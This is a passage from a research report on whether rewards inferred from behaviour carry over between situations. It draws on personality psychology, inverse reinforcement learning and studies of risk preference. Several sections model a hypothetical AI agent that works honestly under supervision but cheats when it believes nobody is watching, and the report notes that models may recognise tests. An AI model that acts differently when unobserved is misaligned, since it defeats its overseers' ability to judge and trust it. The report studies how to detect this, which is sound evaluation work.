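Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Differences in Contingencies Between Situation Characteristics and Personality States*, estimated such slopes in five studies with 952 people and 32,052 reports. The slopes varied substantially between people and were only weakly related to their traits, so they contain information that a trait questionnaire would miss. Their average reliability was .47, similar to that at the summer camp. Their stability over short periods averaged .43 even after correction for measurement error, which fits the if-then view less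 well. Fleeson's weekly averages, which correlated at about .9, are not quite comparable, but if the slopes are the core of a personality, one would expect them to be more stable than this.

Beckmann, Birney and colleagues (2021), in *Personality dynamics at work*, are more positive about stability. They followed 346 Australian professionals and found that slopes for neuroticism and conscientiousness were relatively stable over time and between working life and laboratory-like sessions. But the slopes and other measures of variability predicted very little else about the participants.

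One problem is that Kuper and colleagues had about 34 reports per person, and estimating a slope takes more data than estimating an average. Such studies also rely on whatever situations come up in people's lives. *Modeling the mind* recommends presenting each person with many situations in which the experimenter has deliberately varied one feature. This gives a more precise estimate of the slope and stronger evidence that the feature causes the change in behaviour.

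### Rewards that take context as an input

If-then patterns are a problem for reward inference only if the observer infers a reward that ignores the situation. A doctor may treat two patients with the same blood pressure and heart rate very differently because one is 30 and the other is 80. An observer who didn't know the patients' ages would think the doctor was inconsistent, or would infer a compromise that suits neither patient.

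Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, let the reward depend on such facts. In the simplest version of their method,

$$R_c(s) = c^{\top} W \phi(s)$$

where $c$ lists facts about the context, such as age and weight, and $\phi(s)$ lists features of the current state, such as blood pressure. $W$ is a table of numbers that determines how much each feature matters in each context. The doctor's priorities change from patient to patient, but $W$ does not. It is the doctor's if-then pattern written as a reward, and the observer's job is to infer $W$ from the doctor's decisions. Belogolovsky and colleagues applied the approach to the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and report that it generalised to contexts absent from the demonstrations, while a method that copied the expert's actions struggled.

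*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps more of the reward fixed. In its example, a person doesn't mind a kitchen robot's arm passing over the stove while the stove is off, but wants the arm to stay further away as the stove heats up. The usual approach would learn a new reward for the hot stove. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say that the person always values safety over speed, and that heat changes only how much *distance from the stove* matters to safety.

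The robot therefore learns the two parts separately. To learn the effect of context, it shows someone two scenes and asks which better respects a single feature. If one scene has an empty mug near a laptop and the other has a full mug there, most people would pick the first. If the stove is off in both scenes, any two distances from it are equally good. The robot uses the answers to learn an adjusted version of each feature, then weighs the adjusted features against each other using a fixed set of weights.

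Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, using ten rewards that were not in its training. It needed a tenth as many preference questions as the competing methods to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the method is efficient, but weak evidence about human psychology, because the researchers also simulated the people answering the questions and built them with fixed weights and context-adjusted features. Twelve real people then taught the robot their own preferences, and they differed in how they wanted context to matter. Believers in if-then patterns would expect roughly this result, though the study did not check whether anyone's preferences stayed the same later.

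A reward that takes context as an input is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary fixed reward over a longer list of features, because an observer can always add the patient's age or the stove's temperature to the description of the state. A fixed reward is therefore compatible with almost any amount of variation in behaviour. This helps the position that rewards carry over, but it is also that position's main weakness.

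### Can context explain anything at all?

An observer who can add a new context whenever a prediction fails will never be wrong, and the same is true of one who can add a new value. If a girl leaves the dime on Thursday but takes it on Friday, the observer can count Friday as a new context.

The remedy is again to fix the pattern on some situations and use it to predict others. Take the agent that gains 2.2 by cheating and loses 11 if caught, and so cheats 90% of the time when it sees no risk and 10% of the time when it puts the risk at 40%. One observer explains these two rates with a separate value of cheating for each situation. Another uses a single rule, that cheating is worth 2.2 minus 11 times the risk:

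| Risk of getting caught | Observed cheating | Separate values | Single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | not yet observed | no prediction | 75% |
| 30% | not yet observed | no prediction | 25% |

Both observers use two numbers and fit both observations perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either. Only the second observer's rule predicts the remaining rows, and it would be wrong if the agent cheated 75% of the time at a 30% risk. The same reasoning applies to $W$. With three facts about each patient and four features of their condition, $W$ contains 12 numbers, however many patients the doctor sees. Data from hundreds of patients could easily prove it wrong, whereas a separate reward for each patient would need four new numbers for each one and could never be proved wrong.

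By this standard, the evidence for if-then patterns is real but incomplete. The camp researchers compared each child's pattern with a fresh sample of occasions. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* describes a similar test on 780 smartphone users. A program built a profile of each user from six days of data on how often they opened each app, and was then used to identify users from their data on other days. It identified the right person 36% of the time, compared with about 1 in 780 by chance. When the profiles were based on time spent on each app instead, it was right 39% of the time. Overfitting cannot explain these results, because patterns that existed only in the first six days would not have helped identify users on other days.

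However, both tests used new *occasions* of familiar situations. They show that people's patterns recur, which a situationist like Doris can accept because he allows for local traits. To show that a pattern is a rule and not a list of separate responses, researchers would have to predict a person's behaviour in a type of situation that they had left out. The features from the camp would allow this. Imagine a child whose aggression is 0.5 standard deviations above average when a peer teases, 2 above when an adult warns, and 0.5 below when a peer is friendly. The child apparently reacts 1.5 standard deviations more aggressively to adults than to peers. If that difference holds for pleasant encounters too, the child should score 1 above average when an adult offers praise. If the prediction failed, the researchers would know that "adult or peer" was the wrong feature, or that the features combine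 in a less simple way.

For the agent with a hundred clean tasks, the number of tasks matters less than whether the supervision varied. If the agent still worked honestly when the supervisor was plainly distracted, the record is some evidence of how it responds to risk. A clean record under constant supervision is almost no evidence of this, because an agent that follows the single rule above and is certain of getting caught would cheat only about once in 6,600 tasks. It would have a 98.5% chance of completing a hundred tasks without cheating, but would cheat nine times out of ten once it believed that nobody was watching.

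## How much a choice reveals when the situation leaves little freedom

Constant supervision is what psychologists call a strong situation, one that pushes everyone towards the same behaviour. The stock example is a traffic light. Almost all drivers stop at red, so seeing a driver stop reveals very little about them. A yellow light is a weaker situation, in which cautious drivers tend to brake and daring ones tend to speed up. Mischel argued in the 1970s that traits affect behaviour much less in strong situations than in weak ones.

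### What makes a situation strong

For decades, researchers measured situational strength with whatever measures were available, such as how much autonomy a job offered or how much office politics employees reported. *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorted these measures into four facets: clarity, consistency, constraints and consequences.

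Clarity is how easily people can tell what they are supposed to do, so step-by-step instructions strengthen a situation. Consistency is how well the instructions and other cues agree. Two managers who give conflicting orders weaken the situation, because employees fall back on their own inclinations. Constraints are outside limits on what a person is free to decide, including rules and monitoring. Consequences are how much a person's actions affect them or anyone else. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) contrasts explosives handlers, whose job requires them to be careful, with tour guides, whose carefulness depends mainly on their personality.

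The four facets can change separately. When the supervisor leaves, the agent with a hundred clean tasks loses a constraint and probably expects milder consequences, but its instructions may be as clear as before. The overall strength of such a situation is hard to judge. García-Arroyo, Cárdenas Moncayo and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Relationship between Situational Strength and Burnout*, note that researchers don't yet know how the facets combine.

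### Nuclear technicians and poets

Mischel's claim implies that a personality questionnaire should predict job performance better in weak occupations, which leave workers more freedom, than in strong ones. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, tested this for conscientiousness by pooling earlier studies. The correlation with performance was .09 in the strongest occupations, such as operating nuclear equipment or driving a subway train, and .24 in the weakest, such as writing poetry. Dalal and colleagues point out that the usual overall estimate, .13, hides this difference. Dunlap's formula converts these correlations into a 53% chance that the more conscientious of two people performs better in the strongest occupations and a 58% chance in the weakest.

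The gap is modest, and situational strength may not be the only reason for it. Nuclear plants presumably try not to hire careless people. If all the technicians are conscientious, differences in conscientiousness can't explain much about how well they work.

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, extended the test to all five broad traits. They collected correlations between traits and job performance from 125 studies, each of a single occupation. They looked up the occupations in O\*NET, a database that rates jobs from 0 to 100 on features such as freedom to make decisions. Ticket agents score low on this freedom and judges score high. Some features concern how people do the work, namely how structured and varied it is and how much discretion they have, and others concern its outcomes, such as how serious a mistake would be.

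All five traits predicted performance better in jobs that left people free to decide how to work. Serious outcomes weakened the link only for agreeableness and openness. For the situations that constrain people least, Judge and Zapata's model predicts correlations of .29 for extraversion, .31 for agreeableness and .16 for openness, compared with averages of .12, .11 and .08. Freedom may therefore double what a trait questionnaire can predict, but even then, the person with the higher trait score performs better than the other in only about 60% of pairs. Judge and Zapata acknowledge that job performance is an indirect measure of behaviour, since it depends on what an employer values.

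### Do strong situations make people alike?

In *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, Cooper and Withey (2009) traced the history of Mischel's idea and argued that it had become conventional wisdom with little direct support. Part of the problem is that the idea combines two claims, that people behave more alike in strong situations and that their personality has less influence on what they do there.

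There is now good evidence that people behave more alike in strong situations. Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting situational strength*, pooled 301 results from games in which 25,670 people could cooperate or look after themselves, and found that behaviour varied less when the situation was strong. Behaviour also varied less as ratings of perceived strength rose, across the 138 experimental conditions that had such ratings.

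*Situation Strength as a Basis for Interactions in Psychological Models* gives the usual reason to expect personality to matter less when people behave alike, which is that uniform behaviour can't vary with personality. But whether personality matters less depends on which differences the situation removes. If clear instructions only stop people from pressing the wrong button by accident, their choices will vary less, but the remaining variation will depend more on what they want. Li and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that personality has less influence in strong situations.

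Tests of that claim have had mixed results. *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of 17 manufacturing organisations in which conscientiousness predicted safe behaviour less well where the safety climate was strong. *Situational Strength as a Moderator* (Bowling, Khazon and colleagues) found that constraints weakened the link between job satisfaction and performance, although job satisfaction is an attitude rather than a trait. According to García-Arroyo and colleagues, consequences did not weaken that link in the same study, and a separate test by Lozano did not consistently support the hypothesis.

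In *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, Markowitz and Levine (2021) gave 114 students four minutes of number puzzles and told them they could earn 25 cents for each one solved. Half the students shredded their worksheets before reporting a score, so they could lie without being caught. The others handed theirs in. Students who described themselves as honest and modest got lower scores, and this was clearest among those who handed in their worksheets. In that group, the trait correlated at −.40 even with the number of puzzles actually solved, which cheating cannot explain. The experiment suggests that the effects of personality differ between situations, but it is too small and noisy to show how.

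### Weak is not enough

Someone with a free afternoon in a library can do more or less as they like, but watching them will not show whether they are brave. According to Tett and Guterman's 2000 work on trait activation, people express a trait when the situation contains cues relevant to it. Judge and Zapata explain that a cue is relevant if someone's response, or failure to respond, indicates how strongly they have the trait. For example, danger is relevant to courage, and a chance to gain by deceiving someone is relevant to honesty.

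In Judge and Zapata's data, extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that involved social skills, competition or angry people. Agreeableness predicted it less well in competitive jobs. Relevance mattered more than strength in most of their comparisons. In the main one, relevance accounted for 59% to 82% of what their model explained, depending on the trait. Strength explained more when they entered its six components separately, but it exceeded relevance only for openness.

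They predicted that conscientiousness would matter more in jobs that require attention to detail, but it mattered less. When they looked at parts of the trait separately, dutifulness did predict performance better in such jobs, while striving for achievement predicted it less well. Picking situations relevant to a trait therefore requires knowing what the trait consists of. The same difficulty arises with prosocial behaviour. *Situational Affordances for Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus, Thielmann and Balliet, 2019) starts from findings that a trait called Honesty-Humility predicts such behaviour best in particular kinds of situation. But *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (2024), with 2,479 participants and six economic games, found only mixed support for the idea that four different tendencies each matter in their own kind of situation.

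### Situations as exam questions

An exam question doesn't help tell students apart if all of them can answer it, or none can. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* (Schmitt, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2013) applies this idea to situations. Almost nobody lashes out over a trivial slight, and nearly everyone may do so after an extreme provocation, so a moderate provocation best distinguishes aggressive people from peaceful ones.

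Schmitt and colleagues link their proposal to the Rasch model, which test designers use to describe the chance that a person gets a question right:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. For aggression, $\theta$ is the person's aggressiveness, and a stronger provocation means a lower $b$. The formula is the same as Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with $\theta - b$ as the difference in their value and $\beta$ at 1. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the probability is one half, and a small difference in $\theta$ between two people has its largest effect on the probability.

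In this model, strong situations reduce the differences between people but don't eliminate them. Schmitt and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model by Marshall and Brown, in which a strong enough provocation makes everyone react alike. But in all three of Marshall and Brown's own studies, people with aggressive personalities reported more anger than others after the strongest provocation.

Schmitt and colleagues also apply the idea of strength to people. A strong person has a trait so extreme that they behave in much the same way almost everywhere. An agent with a powerful aversion to cheating would be honest with or without a supervisor, but when supervised, it looks much like an agent with no such aversion.

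Treating situations as exam questions may also explain an odd result in Li's doctoral thesis, *Unlocking Personality*. When people could lie for a reward, strong situations sometimes amplified individual differences, provided they also gave people room to express the trait. If hardly anyone will lie for a few pennies, a larger reward may tempt some people and not others, making behaviour less uniform. High stakes make people more alike only if they favour what most people were already doing or are large enough to sway nearly everybody. This could be one reason the evidence on consequences is weaker than the evidence on constraints.

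### What a supervised choice is worth

The following calculation is original to this report. It treats supervision as an exam question that is too easy.

Suppose one agent gives honesty a weight of +1 and another gives it a weight of −1, so that the second mildly prefers to cheat. A supervisor adds an incentive of 5 for working honestly. With $\beta$ at 1, an agent works honestly with probability

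$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w + m)}}$$

where $w$ is the agent's weight on honesty and $m$ is the incentive. This gives:

| Weight on honesty | Honest when supervised | Honest when unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 99.8% | 73% |
| −1 | 98.2% | 27% |

Statisticians measure how much a choice can be expected to reveal about an unknown number such as $w$ by its Fisher information. If $x$ is how much the two options differ in honesty (here, 1), the information in one choice is

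$$I = x^2\, p(1-p)$$

The formula contains both of the psychologists' ideas. Trait activation enters through $x$. If neither option involves any dishonesty, $x$ is zero and the choice gives no information about $w$. Situational strength enters through $p(1-p)$, which is .25 when $p$ is .5 but only about .01 when $p$ is .99, so a choice at .99 gives about one twenty-fifth as much information. One unsupervised choice gives as much information as about 80 supervised ones for the agent with a weight of +1, and as much as about 11 for the other agent.

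Now suppose an observer knows that an agent has one of these two weights and initially considers them equally likely. Here is what the observer should predict after various records:

| Record so far | Odds that the weight is +1 | Honest in next supervised task | Honest in next unsupervised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 99.0% | 50% |
| 100 supervised tasks, all honest | 4.8 to 1 | 99.5% | 65% |
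| 100 supervised tasks, one dishonest | 0.6 to 1 | 98.8% | 45% |
| 2 unsupervised tasks, both honest | 7.4 to 1 | 99.6% | 68% |
| 10 unsupervised tasks, 7 honest | 55 to 1 | 99.7% | 72% |

Behaviour in a strong situation, one that leaves little freedom, reveals little about an agent's values. A hundred honest choices under supervision are weaker evidence of those values than two honest choices without it. Predicting behaviour in a strong situation also requires almost no knowledge of the agent's values, since the predictions for the next supervised task differ by at most one percentage point whatever values are assumed. Inference is least secure from a strong situation to a weak one, where the agent has more freedom, because its values then make a large difference to what it does and its earlier behaviour provides little evidence about them. People usually have this inference in mind when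 they ask whether a well-behaved agent will stay well behaved.

The agent that prefers cheating is about seven times as likely as the other to cheat in any one supervised task, so a single lapse outweighs the evidence from the 99 honest choices around it. Strong situations still carry little information on average because such lapses are rare.

If the agent could have any weight, a clean record would still limit how much it could plausibly like cheating. An agent with a weight below about −1.5 would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100 supervised tasks without cheating. That limit is not very reassuring, because an agent at −1.5 would cheat on 82% of unsupervised tasks. A clean record shows less when supervision is more effective. With an incentive of 10, the limit drops to about −6.5, and an agent with that weight would be honest on about one in 670 unsupervised tasks.

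So far the observer has known how large the incentive is. Without that knowledge, the observer can infer only the sum of the weight and the incentive from supervised choices. An agent that is honest in 98.2% of supervised tasks has a sum of 4, which could be a weight of −1 plus an incentive of 5, +1 plus 3, or −4 plus 8. Agents with these weights would be honest in 27%, 73% and 2% of unsupervised tasks, respectively, but the observer could not tell them apart by watching them for longer under the same supervision. As with the agent in the corridor, the observer has to change the situation. The best change brings the agent close to indifference, as Amin and colleagues' adjustable payments do.

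### Following the same agents through strong and weak tasks

The meta-analyses and Markowitz and Levine's experiment compare different people in strong and weak situations. To find out whether strong situations are poor sources, researchers would need to put the same people, or the same AI agents, through both. They could give each participant a few hundred chances to cheat, with widely varying rewards and risks of getting caught. A separate group could try the tasks first, to identify those in which nearly everyone behaves alike. (With language models, the researchers would also have to check whether the model recognises the unsupervised tasks as tests.)

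They could then estimate each participant's weight on honesty from either strong or weak tasks, and use it to predict choices in other tasks of each kind. If the calculation above is right, predictions for strong tasks should be accurate whichever kind of task the estimate came from, but hardly more accurate than the group average. For weak tasks, estimates from other weak tasks should predict clearly better than the group average, and estimates from the same number of strong tasks only barely better.

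Poor predictions from strong to weak tasks would not be enough to confirm the calculation, because situationists expect them too. The researchers should therefore give some participants enough extra strong tasks to make up for the missing information, about 25 choices at $p$ = .99 for each choice at $p$ = .5. If their predictions then became as good as those from weak tasks, the participants would have had the same weight in both kinds of task, and the earlier predictions would have been poor only because each strong task gives little information about it. If the predictions stayed poor even though the researchers had measured the incentives correctly, the weight would probably have changed with the situation, as situationists and defenders of if-then patterns would expect.

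## Do preferences measured in one task predict people's choices in another?

Cheating is hard to study because people hide it, but few people mind revealing whether they would take €5 for certain over a coin toss for €12. Researchers have therefore measured risk preferences in hundreds of ways, often several times in the same person. If these preferences belong to the person and not to the task, measuring them in one task should help predict the person's choices in another. These studies are the closest there is to a test of reward transfer in humans.

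### Thirty-nine measures of one preference

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a single day. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes, such as how willing people were to take risks with their health or money. Eight recorded how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things. Nine came from tasks in which people made choices, mostly for real money. In one task, participants pumped up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if the balloon burst.

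These are the average correlations between different measures, after allowing for age, sex and city:

| | Attitudes | Frequency of risky acts | Choices in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | .20 | .13 | .06 |
| Frequency of risky acts | | .18 | .03 |
| Choices in tasks | | | .08 |

With a correlation of .08, a person who takes more risks than another in one task has about a 53% chance of also taking more risks in the next. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone on each task and averaged each person's ranks. The averages looked almost the same as if they had shuffled the ranks at random.

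They then looked for a general factor, a single score for each person that captures what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests. They found one, and it was very stable. Among 109 people who repeated everything six months later, scores on the two occasions correlated at .85. The factor accounted for 61% of the variation that their statistical model explained, or about a fifth of the total, because the model explained only 31%. But it explained little or nothing of what people did in the choice tasks.

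So people seem to have a general taste for risk, but it shows in what they report about themselves and hardly at all in the tasks economists use to infer preferences. Frey and colleagues doubt that the questionnaires agree only because people have a fixed image of themselves. In research on impulsivity, a related trait, descriptions by people who know someone correlate at about .5 with that person's self-description, but at only about .1 with choice tasks. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires by recalling many episodes from their lives, which would give self-reports the benefits of aggregation.

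Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found much the same divide on a far larger scale. They pooled 358 measures of people's taste for risk from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. They estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error, and its convergent validity, which is how well it agrees with other measures of supposedly the same thing:

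| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | .61 | .41 |
| Frequency of risky acts | .60 | .21 |
| Choices in tasks | .25 | .20 |

Measures of different kinds correlated at about .1 or less, and the average correlation over all pairs was .17. Reliability varied a lot by topic. It was .91 for people's reports of how much they smoked, but only .18 for their reports of ethically risky behaviour.

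Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that choice tasks may do badly because they are strong situations, in which people tend to behave alike. That may be part of the explanation, but Frey and colleagues found that people differed from one another about as much in the choice tasks as on the attitude questionnaires. Their rank order changed from one task to another.

### Six choices at an aluminium company

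People playing for a few euros in a laboratory may not try very hard. *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) examines decisions that mattered more. Its subjects were 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer, who chose how much insurance to buy for medical treatment, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability, and how to invest their pension savings. The researchers could rank the options in each decision by how much financial risk they left the employee with. Alcoa had introduced new benefits in 2004, so employees had to make many of the decisions afresh.

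Employees who took more risk than their colleagues with one kind of insurance tended to do so with the others. The rank correlations between choices averaged .27, and the lowest was .17. They were highest for similar kinds of cover, at .59 for the two disability policies and .40 for medical treatment and drugs. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given choice about four times as well as detailed demographic data did.

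A person who expects to fall ill might buy more of every kind of insurance without being especially cautious. To test for this, Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims. The correlations hardly fell, which suggests that they mostly reflect preferences.

By contrast, the pension choice had correlations of only .03 to .06 with the insurance choices. These were somewhat higher among older and better-paid employees, but still below .1. The paperwork may explain part of the difference, since employees picked all their insurance on one worksheet during the same few weeks and arranged their pension investments separately. A habit of ticking the safest box on every line could make their insurance choices look consistent, but might not carry over to their pensions.

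Einav and colleagues also did something close to reward inference. Under a standard economic model, each choice implies a range of possible values for a person's risk aversion. If the ranges from all six choices overlap, a single value can explain all of them. Without further adjustments, all six ranges overlapped for fewer than one employee in ten.

They then gave each of the six decisions its own multiplier, the same for every employee. A multiplier can account for anything that shifts everybody's choices in one decision, such as a general tendency to underestimate the chance of needing expensive drugs. When they chose the multipliers to make as many people as possible consistent, the consistent share rose to about 30%. Nearly all the increase came from giving the pension decision its own multiplier.

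The stricter test measures absolute consistency, while the one with multipliers measures, roughly, whether people keep their place relative to their colleagues. Even 30% is generous, because it includes the 5% who took the safest option every time, whom the model would count as consistent whatever their reasons. For the five insurance choices alone, the share is 38%, but people who always took the safest option account for 26 of those 38 percentage points. The correlations are therefore better evidence of a common preference than the overlap is.

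### Generous in the laboratory, generous in the square?

Economists usually measure generosity with games. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. In other games, players contribute to a shared fund or trust a stranger to return a loan.

People are moderately consistent across such games. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, found positive correlations between cooperative choices in different games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* found that people who gave a lot in one game also tended to trust, donate and contribute in others, and that people who punished unfair players also tended to reject unfair offers. But how much people gave was mostly unrelated or negatively related to how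 readily they punished.

Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory is harder. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, had the same people play seven games and fill in a questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. As they left a later session, participants encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody. Their choices in the games did not significantly explain what they did then.

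This is partly because each participant faced only one situation, once, and single acts are hard to predict. But the games did no better at explaining answers to the questionnaire, which covers 20 kinds of good deed over a lifetime. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list several earlier studies that linked a game to behaviour in the field, though they suspect that researchers were more likely to publish such results. They later pooled this literature and found an average correlation of .14.

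Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tried to improve on that by changing the game. As participants left one session with €15 in small notes and coins, they had to cross a university square where a woman with a charity bucket asked them for a donation. Different groups had earlier played versions of the dictator game that resembled this encounter more or less closely. In the plainest version, participants divided money from the experimenter between themselves and an anonymous student. Other versions added a recipient in real need, money the participants had earned, and a face-to-face request.

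The more of these features the game had, the better it predicted who would donate in the square, and the improvement was large. A few weeks later the same people received an email about volunteering for charities, and the added features did not help predict who would follow the link in it.

This is good evidence for May's claim that habits transfer where situations have elements in common. It is weaker evidence against reward inference than it looks, because a person may care about the needy, dislike refusing people to their face, and have no strong feelings about anonymous students. The plain game would then measure a value that has little to do with behaviour in the square, while the richer game would measure the values that matter there. The richer game should then also predict behaviour in a new situation where a needy person asks for help directly. The experiment leaves this possibility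 open, because clicking on a link in private is not such a situation.

### Butterflies, boxes and learning rates

An observer inferring a reward from people's choices also has to know how they learn and how erratically they choose. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested whether those qualities carry over between tasks. The parameters they estimated describe how people learn and choose, and don't measure what people want.

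One of them is the learning rate, $\alpha$, which sets how far a person's expectation moves towards the latest outcome:

$$\text{new expectation} = \text{old expectation} + \alpha\,(\text{outcome} - \text{old expectation})$$

If someone expects 0.5 points and gets 1, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the expectation to 0.6. Eckstein and colleagues estimated separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. They also estimated decision noise, which in two of the tasks is $1/\beta$ from the Boltzmann formula.

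In one session, 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three tasks. They learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. They looked for gold coins in two boxes, one of which was always empty while the other held a coin three times out of four, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. Finally, they memorised which button went with each picture, with feedback that was always correct. These coefficients show how well a person's value in one task predicted the same person's value in another, after allowing for age, and can be read much like correlations:

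| | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | .28 | .19 | .04 |
| Learning rate, good outcomes | .13 | .23 | −.07 |
| Learning rate, bad outcomes | – | – | −.12 |

Eckstein and colleagues conclude in their summary that decision noise generalises to some extent and learning rates do not. In the table, though, the learning rate for good outcomes transferred between the same pairs of tasks as decision noise did. Neither transferred between the boxes task and the buttons task, which had the least in common.

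How quickly people learned from bad outcomes in one task didn't predict how quickly they did so in the other. The relationship may even have been negative, though chance could explain a coefficient as small as −.12. A negative relationship would make sense, because the tasks call for different responses to a bad outcome. A button that earns nothing is certainly the wrong one, so a good learner reacts at once, but an empty box may still be the right one, so a good learner waits for more evidence. Someone who is good at both tasks will therefore have a high learning rate from bad outcomes in the button task and a low one in the box task.

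Average learning rates and decision noise also differed between tasks. The average learning rate from good outcomes was .07 for buttons, .22 for butterflies and .77 for boxes, and such differences between tasks were larger than the differences between people within a task. Decision noise was about three and a half times higher for boxes than for butterflies. This matters for reward inference because an observer can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value from people's choices. An observer who assumed the noise was the same in both tasks would conclude that people cared three and a half times less about gold coins than about pleasing butterflies.

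### Whose record improves the prediction?

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to predict people's choices directly, without such parameters. The model is given a description of one task (the source), a record of what somebody did in it, and a description of another task (the target). It then predicts what that person chose in the target.

The training data came from 601 people, of whom 591 allowed the researchers to publish their records. The 12 tasks fall into four families. In trade-off tasks, people choose between safe and risky options, or between money now and more money later. In bandit tasks, they learn by trial and error which option gives the best reward. In structure tasks, they classify figures, estimate quantities or pick the odd one out of three pictures. In social tasks, they divide or share money. Each person did all the tasks in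 two of the families. The researchers tested the model on people whose records were not used in training.

A model might predict well just because it knows how people in general behave. Asano and colleagues therefore compared its error when it had the person's own record from the source task, when it had somebody else's record instead, and when it had none. The error is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice. An error of .790 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45%, and .889 to about 41%. The last column is the share of the total improvement that requires the record to be the person's own:

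| Target tasks | No record | Another person's | The person's own | Share specific to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | .889 | .858 | .790 | 69% |
| Bandit | .810 | .798 | .774 | 67% |
| Social | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 | 90% |
| Structure | .804 | .786 | .780 | 25% |

For trade-off tasks, giving the model any person's record reduces the error by .031, presumably because it provides an example of how people respond. Using the record of the person being predicted reduces the error by another .068. For structure tasks, the total reduction is .024, of which only .006 is specific to the person. This is unsurprising, since tasks such as classifying triangles leave little room for personal taste.

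This looks like strong evidence of transfer, until one checks which source tasks the comparison includes. Each figure is an average over three kinds of source, and one of them is the target task itself. An appendix gives the results separately. Here is how much the error fell when the model had the person's own record instead of somebody else's:

| Source | Trade-off | Bandit | Social | Structure |
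|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | .130 | .042 | .121 | .014 |
| Another task in the same family | .075 | .028 | .036 | .004 |
| A task in a different family | .002 | .002 | .005 | .000 |

Records of a person's choices in other tasks from the same family clearly helped predict their choices. For example, how someone chooses between lotteries seems to help predict how long they will keep drawing from a deck that contains a few losing cards. Records from a different family of tasks were almost no help. For trade-off tasks, they raised the typical probability assigned to the person's actual choice from 51.8% to 51.9%.

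Asano and colleagues also tested whether they could use the model's internal activity, recorded after it read a person's record from the source task, to predict whether that person was above or below the median on a tendency in the target task. For trade-off tendencies such as risk-taking, the predictions were right 75% of the time when the two tasks came from the same family, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from different families.

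A defender of stable rewards could fairly object that their theory does not predict transfer between tasks that involve different values. For example, it does not link people's generosity to how they classify triangles. This objection is weaker for bandit and trade-off tasks, since both include choices between a safe option and a risky one, but the published figures do not separate that pair from the rest.

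The test also makes it hard for the source record to improve predictions. The model predicts each choice in the target task using the person's earlier choices in that task, so the source record helps only if it adds information that those choices don't provide. It would probably help most with the first choice, which is also the one that someone facing a new situation most wants to predict. Each pair of families had only about 20 test participants, so the test could easily have missed a small amount of transfer.

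### How much of this is measurement error?

Two tasks can measure exactly the same preference and still correlate weakly, because each measures it badly. Suppose a person's score is a true tendency plus random error. If a task's reliability is .5, half of the variation in scores comes from true differences, and the scores correlate with the true tendency at $\sqrt{.5}$, or about .71. When researchers compare two such tasks, the error weakens the correlation twice, once for each task. Dividing by both factors undoes this:

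$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

If two tasks each have a reliability of .5, an observed correlation of .15 between them implies a true correlation of .15/.5, or .30. The chance that whichever of two people scores higher on one task also scores higher on the other would be 60% if the tasks measured them perfectly, instead of 55%.

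The denominator is useful in its own right. It is the correlation that researchers would observe if the two tasks measured an identical preference and error were the only problem. Here are both numbers for the risk studies. They are rough, because they come from dividing one average by another:

| Comparison | Observed | Highest possible, given the error | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choice tasks, Frey and colleagues | .08 | .46 | .17 |
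| Attitudes and choice tasks, Frey and colleagues | .06 | .56 | .11 |
| Two choice tasks, Bagaïni and colleagues | .20 | .25 | .80 |
| Attitudes and choice tasks, Bagaïni and colleagues | .10 | .39 | .26 |

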